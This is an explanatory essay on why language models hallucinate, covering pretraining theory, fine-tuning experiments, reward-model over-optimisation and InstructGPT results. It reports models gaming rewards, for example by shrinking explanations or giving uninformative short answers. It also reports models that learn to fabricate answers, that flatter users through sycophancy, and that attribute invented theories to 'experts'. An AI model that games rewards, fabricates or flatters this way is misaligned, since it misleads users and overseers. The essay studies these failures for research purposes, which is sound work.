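Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, told Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* in November 2026 that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The preprint limits this claim to pretrained models. A program that used a calculator and a list of stored answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can make a chat model more like this program, but only by moving its probabilities away from those of ordinary text. That shift isn't enough by itself, since becoming more assertive can also move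 a model's probabilities away from those of ordinary text.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn grammatical patterns from some sentences and apply them to others, but it can only guess a birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people who appear in it only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements will be about people who don't appear in the sample.

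Facts seen once are therefore a gauge of how many facts are missing. The theorem does not require the model to forget them. With 364 wrong dates per person and N training examples, the share of false answers is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the share seen once is 20% and δ is zero, this gives about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20% in the larger case, so the estimate is nearly exact there. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in any large body of text, and models rarely get them wrong.

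The theorem doesn't account for every error that starts in pretraining. Book and article titles usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models may also copy falsehoods from their training text. For questions with only two possible answers, the general bound is uninformative because |V|/|E| is at least 1, so a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

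Models also make errors about facts they have learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of these errors to associations that are very common in pretraining text. In one example, a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers a choice between Fermi and Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because text often links his name to the theory. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates for eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of these errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

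The evidence linking the errors to pretraining is weaker than the evidence that the models had the facts. In the mathematical account by Hu and colleagues, the model outputs the more frequent association, but they assume that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. The tests also used finished models, so training after pretraining may have contributed to the errors.

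### Learning to answer without knowing

Supervised fine-tuning could add a second source of error. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained how in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness, which the news site The Decoder summarised. He compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, which the model learns to use during fine-tuning. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training the model to answer "sci-fi" when asked for the genre teaches it to report what it has stored. If the graph doesn't contain the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training the model to give the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without having the fact stored. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which facts the model has stored.

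Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by sorting facts according to how often a model already answered questions about them correctly. They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google, and questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and sorted the rest by whether the most likely answer was always, sometimes or never correct.

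They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures and tested it on other questions. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point, which came after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes, when the model had fitted every example.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on facts the model had always recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
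| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Recalled only in random samples | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. Accuracy fell late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In a regression over all the mixtures, fitting unknown examples that made up a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, while fitting the same number of known examples raised it by about 0.7. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

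Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the harm. After 50 passes over equal numbers of known and unknown facts, ordinary fine-tuning gave 38.8% correct answers and 61.2% false ones. With the replaced answers, the model attempted 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered 34% of all questions correctly and 21% falsely. False answers fell by 40 percentage points and correct ones by about four, without any reinforcement learning.

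### Habit or interference

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, points to a different mechanism. It first reproduced the effect in smaller open models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts it had known, which were kept out of training, peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

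They then taught the model made-up places and the countries they belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than four points at any scale. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for name-like places, 7.2 when a code fragment replaced one piece of each name, 3.8 when fragments replaced two, and 2.1 for pure codes. If fine-tuning taught a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of place should have done similar harm, because the model knew nothing about either.

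Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between similar entries in the model's memory. In their simplified account, each subject has an internal vector, and learning a fact about a new subject changes the scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan. A code's vector overlaps little with Milan's, so learning the code's country barely affects the answer for Milan.

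The remedy they tested resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through known facts, then penalised later versions for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, the same penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The KL penalty in RLHF may protect knowledge similarly, but these experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

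The results are good evidence about forgetting, but they don't address much of Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, while Schulman was mainly concerned with questions it could never answer. A model can keep all its facts and still learn to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. Experiments by Kang and colleagues support that part of the argument. They found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resembled the responses it had seen to unfamiliar examples in training. Both forgetting and learning to invent answers happen during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model is used.

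### What reinforcement learning could add

Schulman thought that language models could estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they knew the answer. In his view, supervised examples could teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so, because that depends on what the particular model knows. Reinforcement learning could teach the model when to do so, because it scores the model's own answers.

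Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that, over many questions, reinforcement learning teaches a model to rely on its internal knowledge or abstain, because an invented answer may occasionally be right but most are wrong and get bad scores. He suggests a very high reward for correct answers, a medium-to-low one for abstentions and a strongly negative one for errors. Because this training can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes produces it, he would first teach the phrase with supervised examples.

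Goldberg concludes that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning because developers don't know what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues later weakened this premise by estimating a model's knowledge from repeated samples and using the estimates to write better supervised examples. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might teach it the missing fact. It can, but slowly, and the experiments show that new facts may displace old ones. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, which show that the model hallucinated more after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

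Schulman had reservations about the reward models OpenAI was then using. They learned from rankings, which record that one answer is better than another but not how much better. Raters also sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, and approved of "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers were also a problem because they usually mix true and false claims, just as a program might contain one error in a hundred lines.

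The first reservation matters because the decision to guess depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A Bradley–Terry reward model derives those gaps from how consistently raters choose. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time. The gaps are then two points and one point, and guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the guess is more than 33% likely to be right. If the two percentages were swapped, the threshold would be 67%. Neither threshold reflects the harm a wrong answer would do. Schulman's case for reinforcement learning therefore depends on a reward that ordinary preference data may not supply.

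### Guessing as the starting point

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a broader version of the argument. Alexander uses the same comparison with an exam-taker as Kalai and colleagues, but applies it to pretraining. He argues that a human student would be too embarrassed to invent an essay on the cotton gin with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but embarrassment doesn't restrain a model, and over trillions of predictions even unlikely guesses sometimes turn out to be right. In this account, a model starts out hallucinating all the time and post-training reduces the rate, so the behaviour to explain is why models sometimes don't hallucinate.

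Pretrained models complete many common facts correctly, as Llama did with the president in 2006, so "all the time" is an exaggeration. Pretraining also penalises wrong guesses. If the next word in a text is "Smith" and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and moving any probability from "Smith" to other surnames increases it. But pretraining doesn't reward declining to guess. The text contains a surname at that point, so moving probability from "Smith" to "I don't know" increases the loss too.

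Alexander also reports that researchers have found deception-related features active in models as they hallucinate, and infers that the models register that they are guessing. This would support Schulman's premise that a model has some sense of what it knows. Training could then teach the model to act on that sense if the reward is good, or to answer even when it is guessing if the reward is bad.

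### Rates in released models

Finished models differ widely in how they answer questions about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received 200 invented species names and a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5-nano treated 0.5% of the names as real, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct treated 92% as real. The larger GPT-5 rejected 97.5%, and Grok 4 rejected 96%. None of the models could have learned anything about these species, so missing facts alone cannot explain the range. The models differed in size and in every stage of training, but at least some had learned to abstain.

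Current models also differ widely. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 86% for GPT-5.5, though on different versions of the benchmark. This rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, which was then the highest accuracy on the benchmark. It therefore gave false answers to about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. A model with the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would give false answers to less than 2% of all questions and abstain on about 41%.

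A fall in such rates from one release to the next doesn't show that the reward has improved, because developers may change the pretraining data, model size, fine-tuning examples and reward all at once. The rates also depend on how the model is run. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons before answering.

Hallucination can fall while the reward gets worse. Suppose an older model lacks the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and its reward leads it to guess wrongly on 40 of them. A newer model has learned more in pretraining and lacks only 30 answers, but a worse reward leads it to guess wrongly on all 30. False answers fall from 40 to 30, although the share of unknown questions on which the model guesses rises from 80% to 100%. A rise in hallucination between releases doesn't necessarily mean the reward got worse either,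 because the model may have lost knowledge in fine-tuning or started to answer harder questions.

### Where errors start and what keeps them

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning produce the reference model, and in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the reward only reweights that model's answers. It can make a common answer rare or dominant, but no reward can introduce an answer that the reference model can never produce.

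The birthday example shows how much each influence can matter. In the table below, the first reference model is the original one. The second also gives the true date 10% of the time, but it gives a false date only 4% of the time and otherwise abstains. One reward gives 1 point for any date and 0 for abstaining. The other gives 1 point for the true date or for abstaining, and 0 for a false date. All figures are for β = 0.5.

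| Reward | False dates after training, starting from 40% | False dates after training, starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Favours any date over abstention | 70% | 16% |
| Marks down only false dates | 8% | 0.6% |

With the reward that favours any date, the original reference model ends with 70% false dates and the better one with 16%. Changing only the reward brings the original model down to 8%. Which change helps more depends on the numbers chosen, so one cannot show in general that the reward is a secondary cause.

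The pretraining theorem is strong evidence that many false answers originate in pretraining, and the fine-tuning experiments identify another source that doesn't depend on a reward. But the theorem applies only to models that still match their training text. To abstain when it lacks a fact, a chat model has to depart from that text, and later training has to teach it to do so. If the reward favours guessing instead, it preserves errors that began in pretraining and can make them more common than in the reference model.

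## Whether stronger optimisation makes fabrication more likely

Optimising harder against the same reward should often produce more hallucination if errors in the reward cause it, but should remove false answers if most of them come from earlier training and the reward is roughly right. Developers can optimise harder by lowering β or training for more steps. They can also do it without training by using best-of-n sampling, which has the model write n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers have studied all three methods, but few have counted false claims.

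### Gold and proxy rewards

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen this happen with reward models, but tracking it with human raters was expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

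The gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score was still climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000.

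With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy size, and only b fell as size increased. Small changes in b matter a lot. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

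Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any distance from that point was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so KL distances are comparable only within one method.

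Later work found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which Dubois and colleagues made 25% of the preference labels wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree, and best-of-n answers got worse once n exceeded 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this kind of rise and fall as common in best-of-n sampling.

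All these studies measured general quality rather than hallucination. The gold reward model was trained on human preferences, so if raters missed invented dates, it probably didn't penalise them. Its score could rise while false claims became more common, or fall because answers became too long while their accuracy stayed the same. Gao and colleagues list the gap between raters' labels and what people actually want as another source of over-optimisation, which their experiment leaves out. Their curves therefore show that optimisation can go too far, but not whether false claims increase before or after the gold score peaks, or at all.

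### Picking the best of n birthdays

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of n samples, so the reward model's errors affect hallucination only by changing how the answers rank. In the example of a little-known researcher's birthday, the reference model gives the true date 10% of the time, gives a false date 40% of the time and abstains otherwise. If false dates score highest, the selected answer is false whenever any of the n samples is false, which has probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ. If false dates score below the true date but above abstention, the selected answer is false when the samples include a false date but not the true one, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. The table shows how often the selected answer is false.

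| n | False dates score lowest | Between the true date and abstention | Tied with the true date, above abstention | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 43% | 80% | 98% |
| 16 | 0% | 19% | 80% | 100% |

False answers take over completely only if the reward model scores false dates above the true one. If it scores them equally, the share of false answers levels off at 80%, which is the share of false dates among all the dates the reference model names. If it gives false dates a middling score, false answers are more common at n = 3 than at n = 1, but less common by n = 16. A developer who compared only n = 1 with n = 3 would therefore conclude that optimisation causes hallucination, while one who compared n = 1 with n = 16 would conclude that it reduces it.

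The fall in the middling case depends on the true date being among the samples. If the model never produces it, the reward model can select only false dates or abstentions, and a larger n makes false answers more common. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, similarly argue that a reward model trained on comparisons can identify the least bad answer but not whether it is good enough, so on hard prompts the risk of accepting a bad answer grows with n. They trained a reward model that also learns which answers are acceptable, and it cut these failures by 70%, but they tested it on the sentiment of film reviews, not on facts.

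### What a KL penalty can prevent

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a KL penalty protects a policy from errors in its reward model. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The protection depends on how common extreme errors are and whether the errors are related to the true value.

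A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that raises its average error by one point must move at least 0.5 nats from the reference model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With heavy tails, the same increase can require almost no movement. Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one in a billion of the reference model's answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand times raises its average error by more than a point and moves only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces answers with errors above a million points, once in a million times, it moves less than 0.00003 nats.

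Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet their answers are no better on average than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty with any positive weight β still allows such policies, although the theorem does not show that training would find them. Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents the problem.

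When the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, stronger optimisation keeps raising the average true value, without limit if V has no upper limit. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each answer by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, exp(X/β) leaves the distribution of V unchanged, while exp(V/β) shifts probability towards better answers. Stronger optimisation means a lower β, which makes this shift larger.

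Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the paper, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with true values between −1 and 1. These errors average zero at every level of quality and have a standard deviation of 2. Yet almost all answers with very high scores have a true value below 1, because a large upward error on a mediocre answer is far more common than an answer that deserves such a score. The average true value of the selected answers therefore stays at about 1 or less, however strict the selection.

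Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02 points. Since the scores looked light-tailed, they attribute the fall in Gao's gold scores to a dependence between error and true value, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

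Ordinary false claims look like the dependent case. A grader that cannot check a birthday gives a false date the same score as the true one, so its error is large when the answer is false and zero when it is true. The KL penalty mainly discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives, but many models often invent dates. In the birthday example, a policy that stops abstaining but otherwise names the same dates in the same proportions is 0.69 nats from the reference model, close to the 0.64 nats of best-of-4 sampling. A penalty weak enough to allow much useful training would therefore probably allow this change too. Capping the reward would not help either, because the scores in the example never exceed 1.

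Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, using summaries of Reddit posts, that distance from the reference model is not harmful in itself. They further trained an ordinary reward model to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-n would select, while still fitting the human preferences. Best-of-n summaries then beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. A policy trained against this reward model with PPO and no KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still performed well. The harm in ordinary training therefore seems to come from answers that the reward model overrates. These results are win rates, not counts of false claims, but they fit Kang, Wallace and colleagues' finding that training against a reward model that does not overrate unfamiliar claims produces more accurate biographies.

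### Errors that do no harm

Some mistakes in a reward barely affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted reward errors by how they change the speed at which true reward rises. They studied a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one prompt, without a KL penalty. Each answer has a logit, a number that the softmax function converts into a probability. If the answers share no features, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

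π(y) · (r(y) − average reward of the policy)

Training quickly makes an answer more likely if the answer scores above average and is already common. Two kinds of reward-model error are therefore mostly harmless. If the policy's average reward is 0.46 and a clumsy falsehood scores 0.2 instead of 0, training still makes the falsehood less likely. A wrong score also has little influence if the policy almost never gives that answer.

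A common false answer with an intermediate score is harmful even though the true answer scores higher. Suppose a model repeats a popular misconception 40% of the time (score 0.9), gives the right answer 10% of the time (score 1), and otherwise abstains (score 0). The average score is 0.46. The misconception's logit grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176, and the right answer's grows at 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054, about a third as fast. If the right answer is rare enough at the start, it can lose probability while the policy concentrates on the misconception. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay in learning the right answer can be arbitrarily long.

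They also simulated such a case, in which the best answer scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first moved most of its probability to the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the mediocre answer also scored −1, the probability moved directly to the best one. Hallucination can therefore rise and later fall during training if a fabricated answer gets a middling score, much as false dates do when β is lowered in the birthday example. Further training would eventually correct the error, but a run that ends during the stall leaves the model hallucinating at close to its peak rate.

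This mechanism fits a single popular misconception better than it fits scattered guesses. If the 40% is spread over 365 wrong dates, each has a probability of about 0.1%, and its logit hardly moves. In a real network, however, different dates share internal features, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the others, and the wrong dates could gain as a group. The paper's general formula includes this effect.

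Shang and colleagues also identify a beneficial error, scoring a mediocre answer lower than it deserves. "I don't know" can be such an answer. Suppose the right date is worth 1, an abstention 0.5 and a false date 0, and the model abstains 50% of the time and gives the right date 10% of the time. With accurate scores, the logit for abstention grows at a rate of 0.075, faster than the 0.065 for the right date. Scoring abstention 0 removes this competition and may help the model learn the date sooner. But it also encourages the model to guess about people who never appear in training. The theory covers one prompt at a time, so it includes the benefit but not this effect on other prompts.

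A reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the outcome of training because errors differ so much in their effects. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores a misranking if the worse answers score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

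Razin and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against reward models of varying quality. One reward model, deliberately designed to give answers nearly equal scores, ranked every pair correctly, but answer quality improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation was negative partly because the comparison included that reward model. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

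With more training, however, quality levelled off sooner with the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters more as optimisation gets stronger. It also matters more in best-of-n sampling, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. Both papers used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, so these results also concern general quality.

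### Experiments that track hallucination

There is little direct evidence. Comparisons of finished models, such as the one by Li and Ng, cannot show how hallucination changed as optimisation became stronger. Few experiments measure hallucination across several settings or training steps, and most of those use a reward designed to reduce it.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of β. Its method trains a model once, rather than once for every value, then combines the next-token logits of the trained model and the reference model, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The mixture approximates a model trained with a KL weight of β/λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues applied this to a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had to turn lists of arguments for and against a proposal into prose without adding anything. Its reward model was meant to discourage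 hallucination. They trained at β = 0.1 and varied λ to get effective values of β from 9 down to 0.01.

With the weakest optimisation, the model added claims, such as that student debt hits low-income borrowers hardest. With stronger optimisation, at an effective β of 0.05, it used only the arguments it was given. At 0.02, it copied them word for word and inserted meaningless fragments. Stronger optimisation removed the added claims before it damaged the writing. However, the paper shows this only in sample outputs and gives no hallucination rates.

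*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also varied β while penalising answers that contained any error. At β = 0.001, over-optimisation led the policy to avoid the penalty by writing very short, uninformative answers. These contained few false claims but did worse in comparisons of overall quality. At β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative.

Training steps are another measure of optimisation. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a model that makes an initial diagnosis and then a final one, trained with a reward that includes a term for hallucination. The share of final diagnoses with hallucinations fell from 85–90% to below 10%, mostly around step 600. The share for initial diagnoses fell only from about 90% to 80%. The model mainly learned to correct hallucinations in its initial diagnoses rather than avoid them.

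A falling error rate can also be misleading. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke a written policy. The reward depended only on the final label, and there was no KL penalty. Over training, the written explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the measured rate of factual errors fell. They attribute most of the fall to the shorter text, which left fewer claims to get wrong. The models did not get better at basing their explanations on the policy text.

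The team also compared models that went straight to reinforcement learning with models that had supervised fine-tuning first. The fine-tuned models kept a coherent format but hallucinated more facts, writing plausible explanations to fit the label. This is direct evidence that fabricated reasoning can occur alongside an outcome-only reward. It does not show that hallucination rises steadily with optimisation, because worse grounding raises the measured rate while shorter explanations lower it.

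Experiments with an ordinary preference reward come closest to the original question, and the best available ones measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a model with 52 billion parameters while reinforcement learning optimised it against a preference model of the same size. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback to suit the user and changed its answers to match the user's beliefs. Its tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend. Agreeing with a false belief produces a false statement, so the change in answers supports the claim that more optimisation can produce more falsehood. But this result covers only prompts in which the user reveals an opinion, and it is little evidence about invented facts such as birthdays.

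*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the sycophancy of a policy as how often it agrees with the user on prompts that imply a false belief. For the exact solution of the RLHF objective, one can calculate how such a rate responds to optimisation. On a single prompt, its slope as 1/β increases is

p · (1 − p) · (average score of agreeing answers − average score of the others)

where p is the current rate of agreement. The same formula holds for fabrication if p is the share of answers that contain a false claim. A developer could therefore estimate the first effect of stronger optimisation before training, by sampling answers from the reference model, checking their facts and comparing the average scores of the false answers and the rest. The estimate would not hold for the whole run, because the averages change as the policy moves.

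## What happens to hallucination after preference training

A more direct test is to measure how often the same model hallucinates before and after preference training. The results differ depending on which earlier training stage is the baseline and which errors the test counts. They already differ within OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that it trained with RLHF and announced in January 2022.

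### InstructGPT at three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then used PPO at β = 0.02 to optimise policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters against a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

OpenAI measured falsehood in two ways. When a request supplied its own source, such as an article to summarise, contractors marked answers that contained information absent from the source. For general knowledge, OpenAI used the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA* (2021), such as whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced the models, gives both results for all three stages, combined across model sizes.

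| Model | Answers with made-up information | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT, after RLHF | 17.2% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT made up information less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changed the TruthfulQA score little, and InstructGPT scored twice as high as the fine-tuned model. Compared with GPT-3, RLHF therefore appears to reduce hallucination on both measures. Compared with the fine-tuned model, it appears to reduce hallucination on TruthfulQA but to increase how often the model makes up information.

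In their summary of the results, Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, and they give InstructGPT's rate of made-up information as 21% instead of 17.2%. GPT-3 is easy to beat on this measure because it often doesn't attempt the task. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it listed similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. A model that treats a request for a summary as the start of a longer document will naturally add material that isn't in the source.

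The rise from 7.8% to 17.2% is consistent with an incomplete reward. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness above helpfulness in the final evaluations. A summary with a plausible extra detail could therefore win a comparison during training and count as a hallucination in the final evaluations.

But the fine-tuned model in the table was probably not the one from which reinforcement learning started. According to the paper's appendix, the fine-tuned baselines went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the starting models for RLHF went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI added pretraining text again during reinforcement learning to stop the models from losing other skills. Either the fewer passes or the pretraining text could have raised the rate of made-up information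 without any fault in the reward. The fine-tuned model may also have written less, which would leave fewer claims to get wrong. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it gave very short answers, based on its results on a different test.

### The same model under different prompts

In the paper's TruthfulQA results, even the wording of the prompt can reverse the comparison. OpenAI tried three prompts: one that began with six example questions and answers, one that told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and one that combined the two. Separate models trained for the purpose judged whether each answer was true. The table shows the share of false answers from the 175-billion-parameter models.

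| Prompt | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT (RLHF with pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 71.6% | 48.5% | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Instruction | 43.0% | 33.5% | 12.1% | 18.5% |
| Both | 56.2% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 39.0% |

With the examples alone, InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the fine-tuned model. With the instruction added, it gave more than twice as many. The version trained without pretraining text did better than the fine-tuned model at all three sizes and under every prompt, while InstructGPT did better in only three of the nine combinations of size and prompt. On this test, optimising against the reward model seems to have reduced false answers, and adding pretraining text seems to have brought many of them back. That supports the view that false answers mostly come from pretraining.

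With the examples alone, about 24% of the fine-tuned model's answers were true but uninformative, as "I have no comment" would be. After RLHF without pretraining text, such answers almost disappeared, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 27% to 75%. The model abstained less and also gave fewer false answers, so it did not merely replace abstentions with guesses.

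However, TruthfulQA is a favourable test for a reward model. A rater can easily find out that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and the same few misconceptions recur in many conversations, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that correct them. It can't learn the birthdays of little-known researchers this way, and neither of OpenAI's tests covers such facts.

Two sample answers from InstructGPT suggest that reward models do not always favour confidence. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because it depended on many factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive hedging arose because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer,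 then added that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state. This reply hedges heavily but still attributes an invented theory to invented experts, so rewarding hedged wording can leave fabrication in place.

### A fall in multiple-choice accuracy

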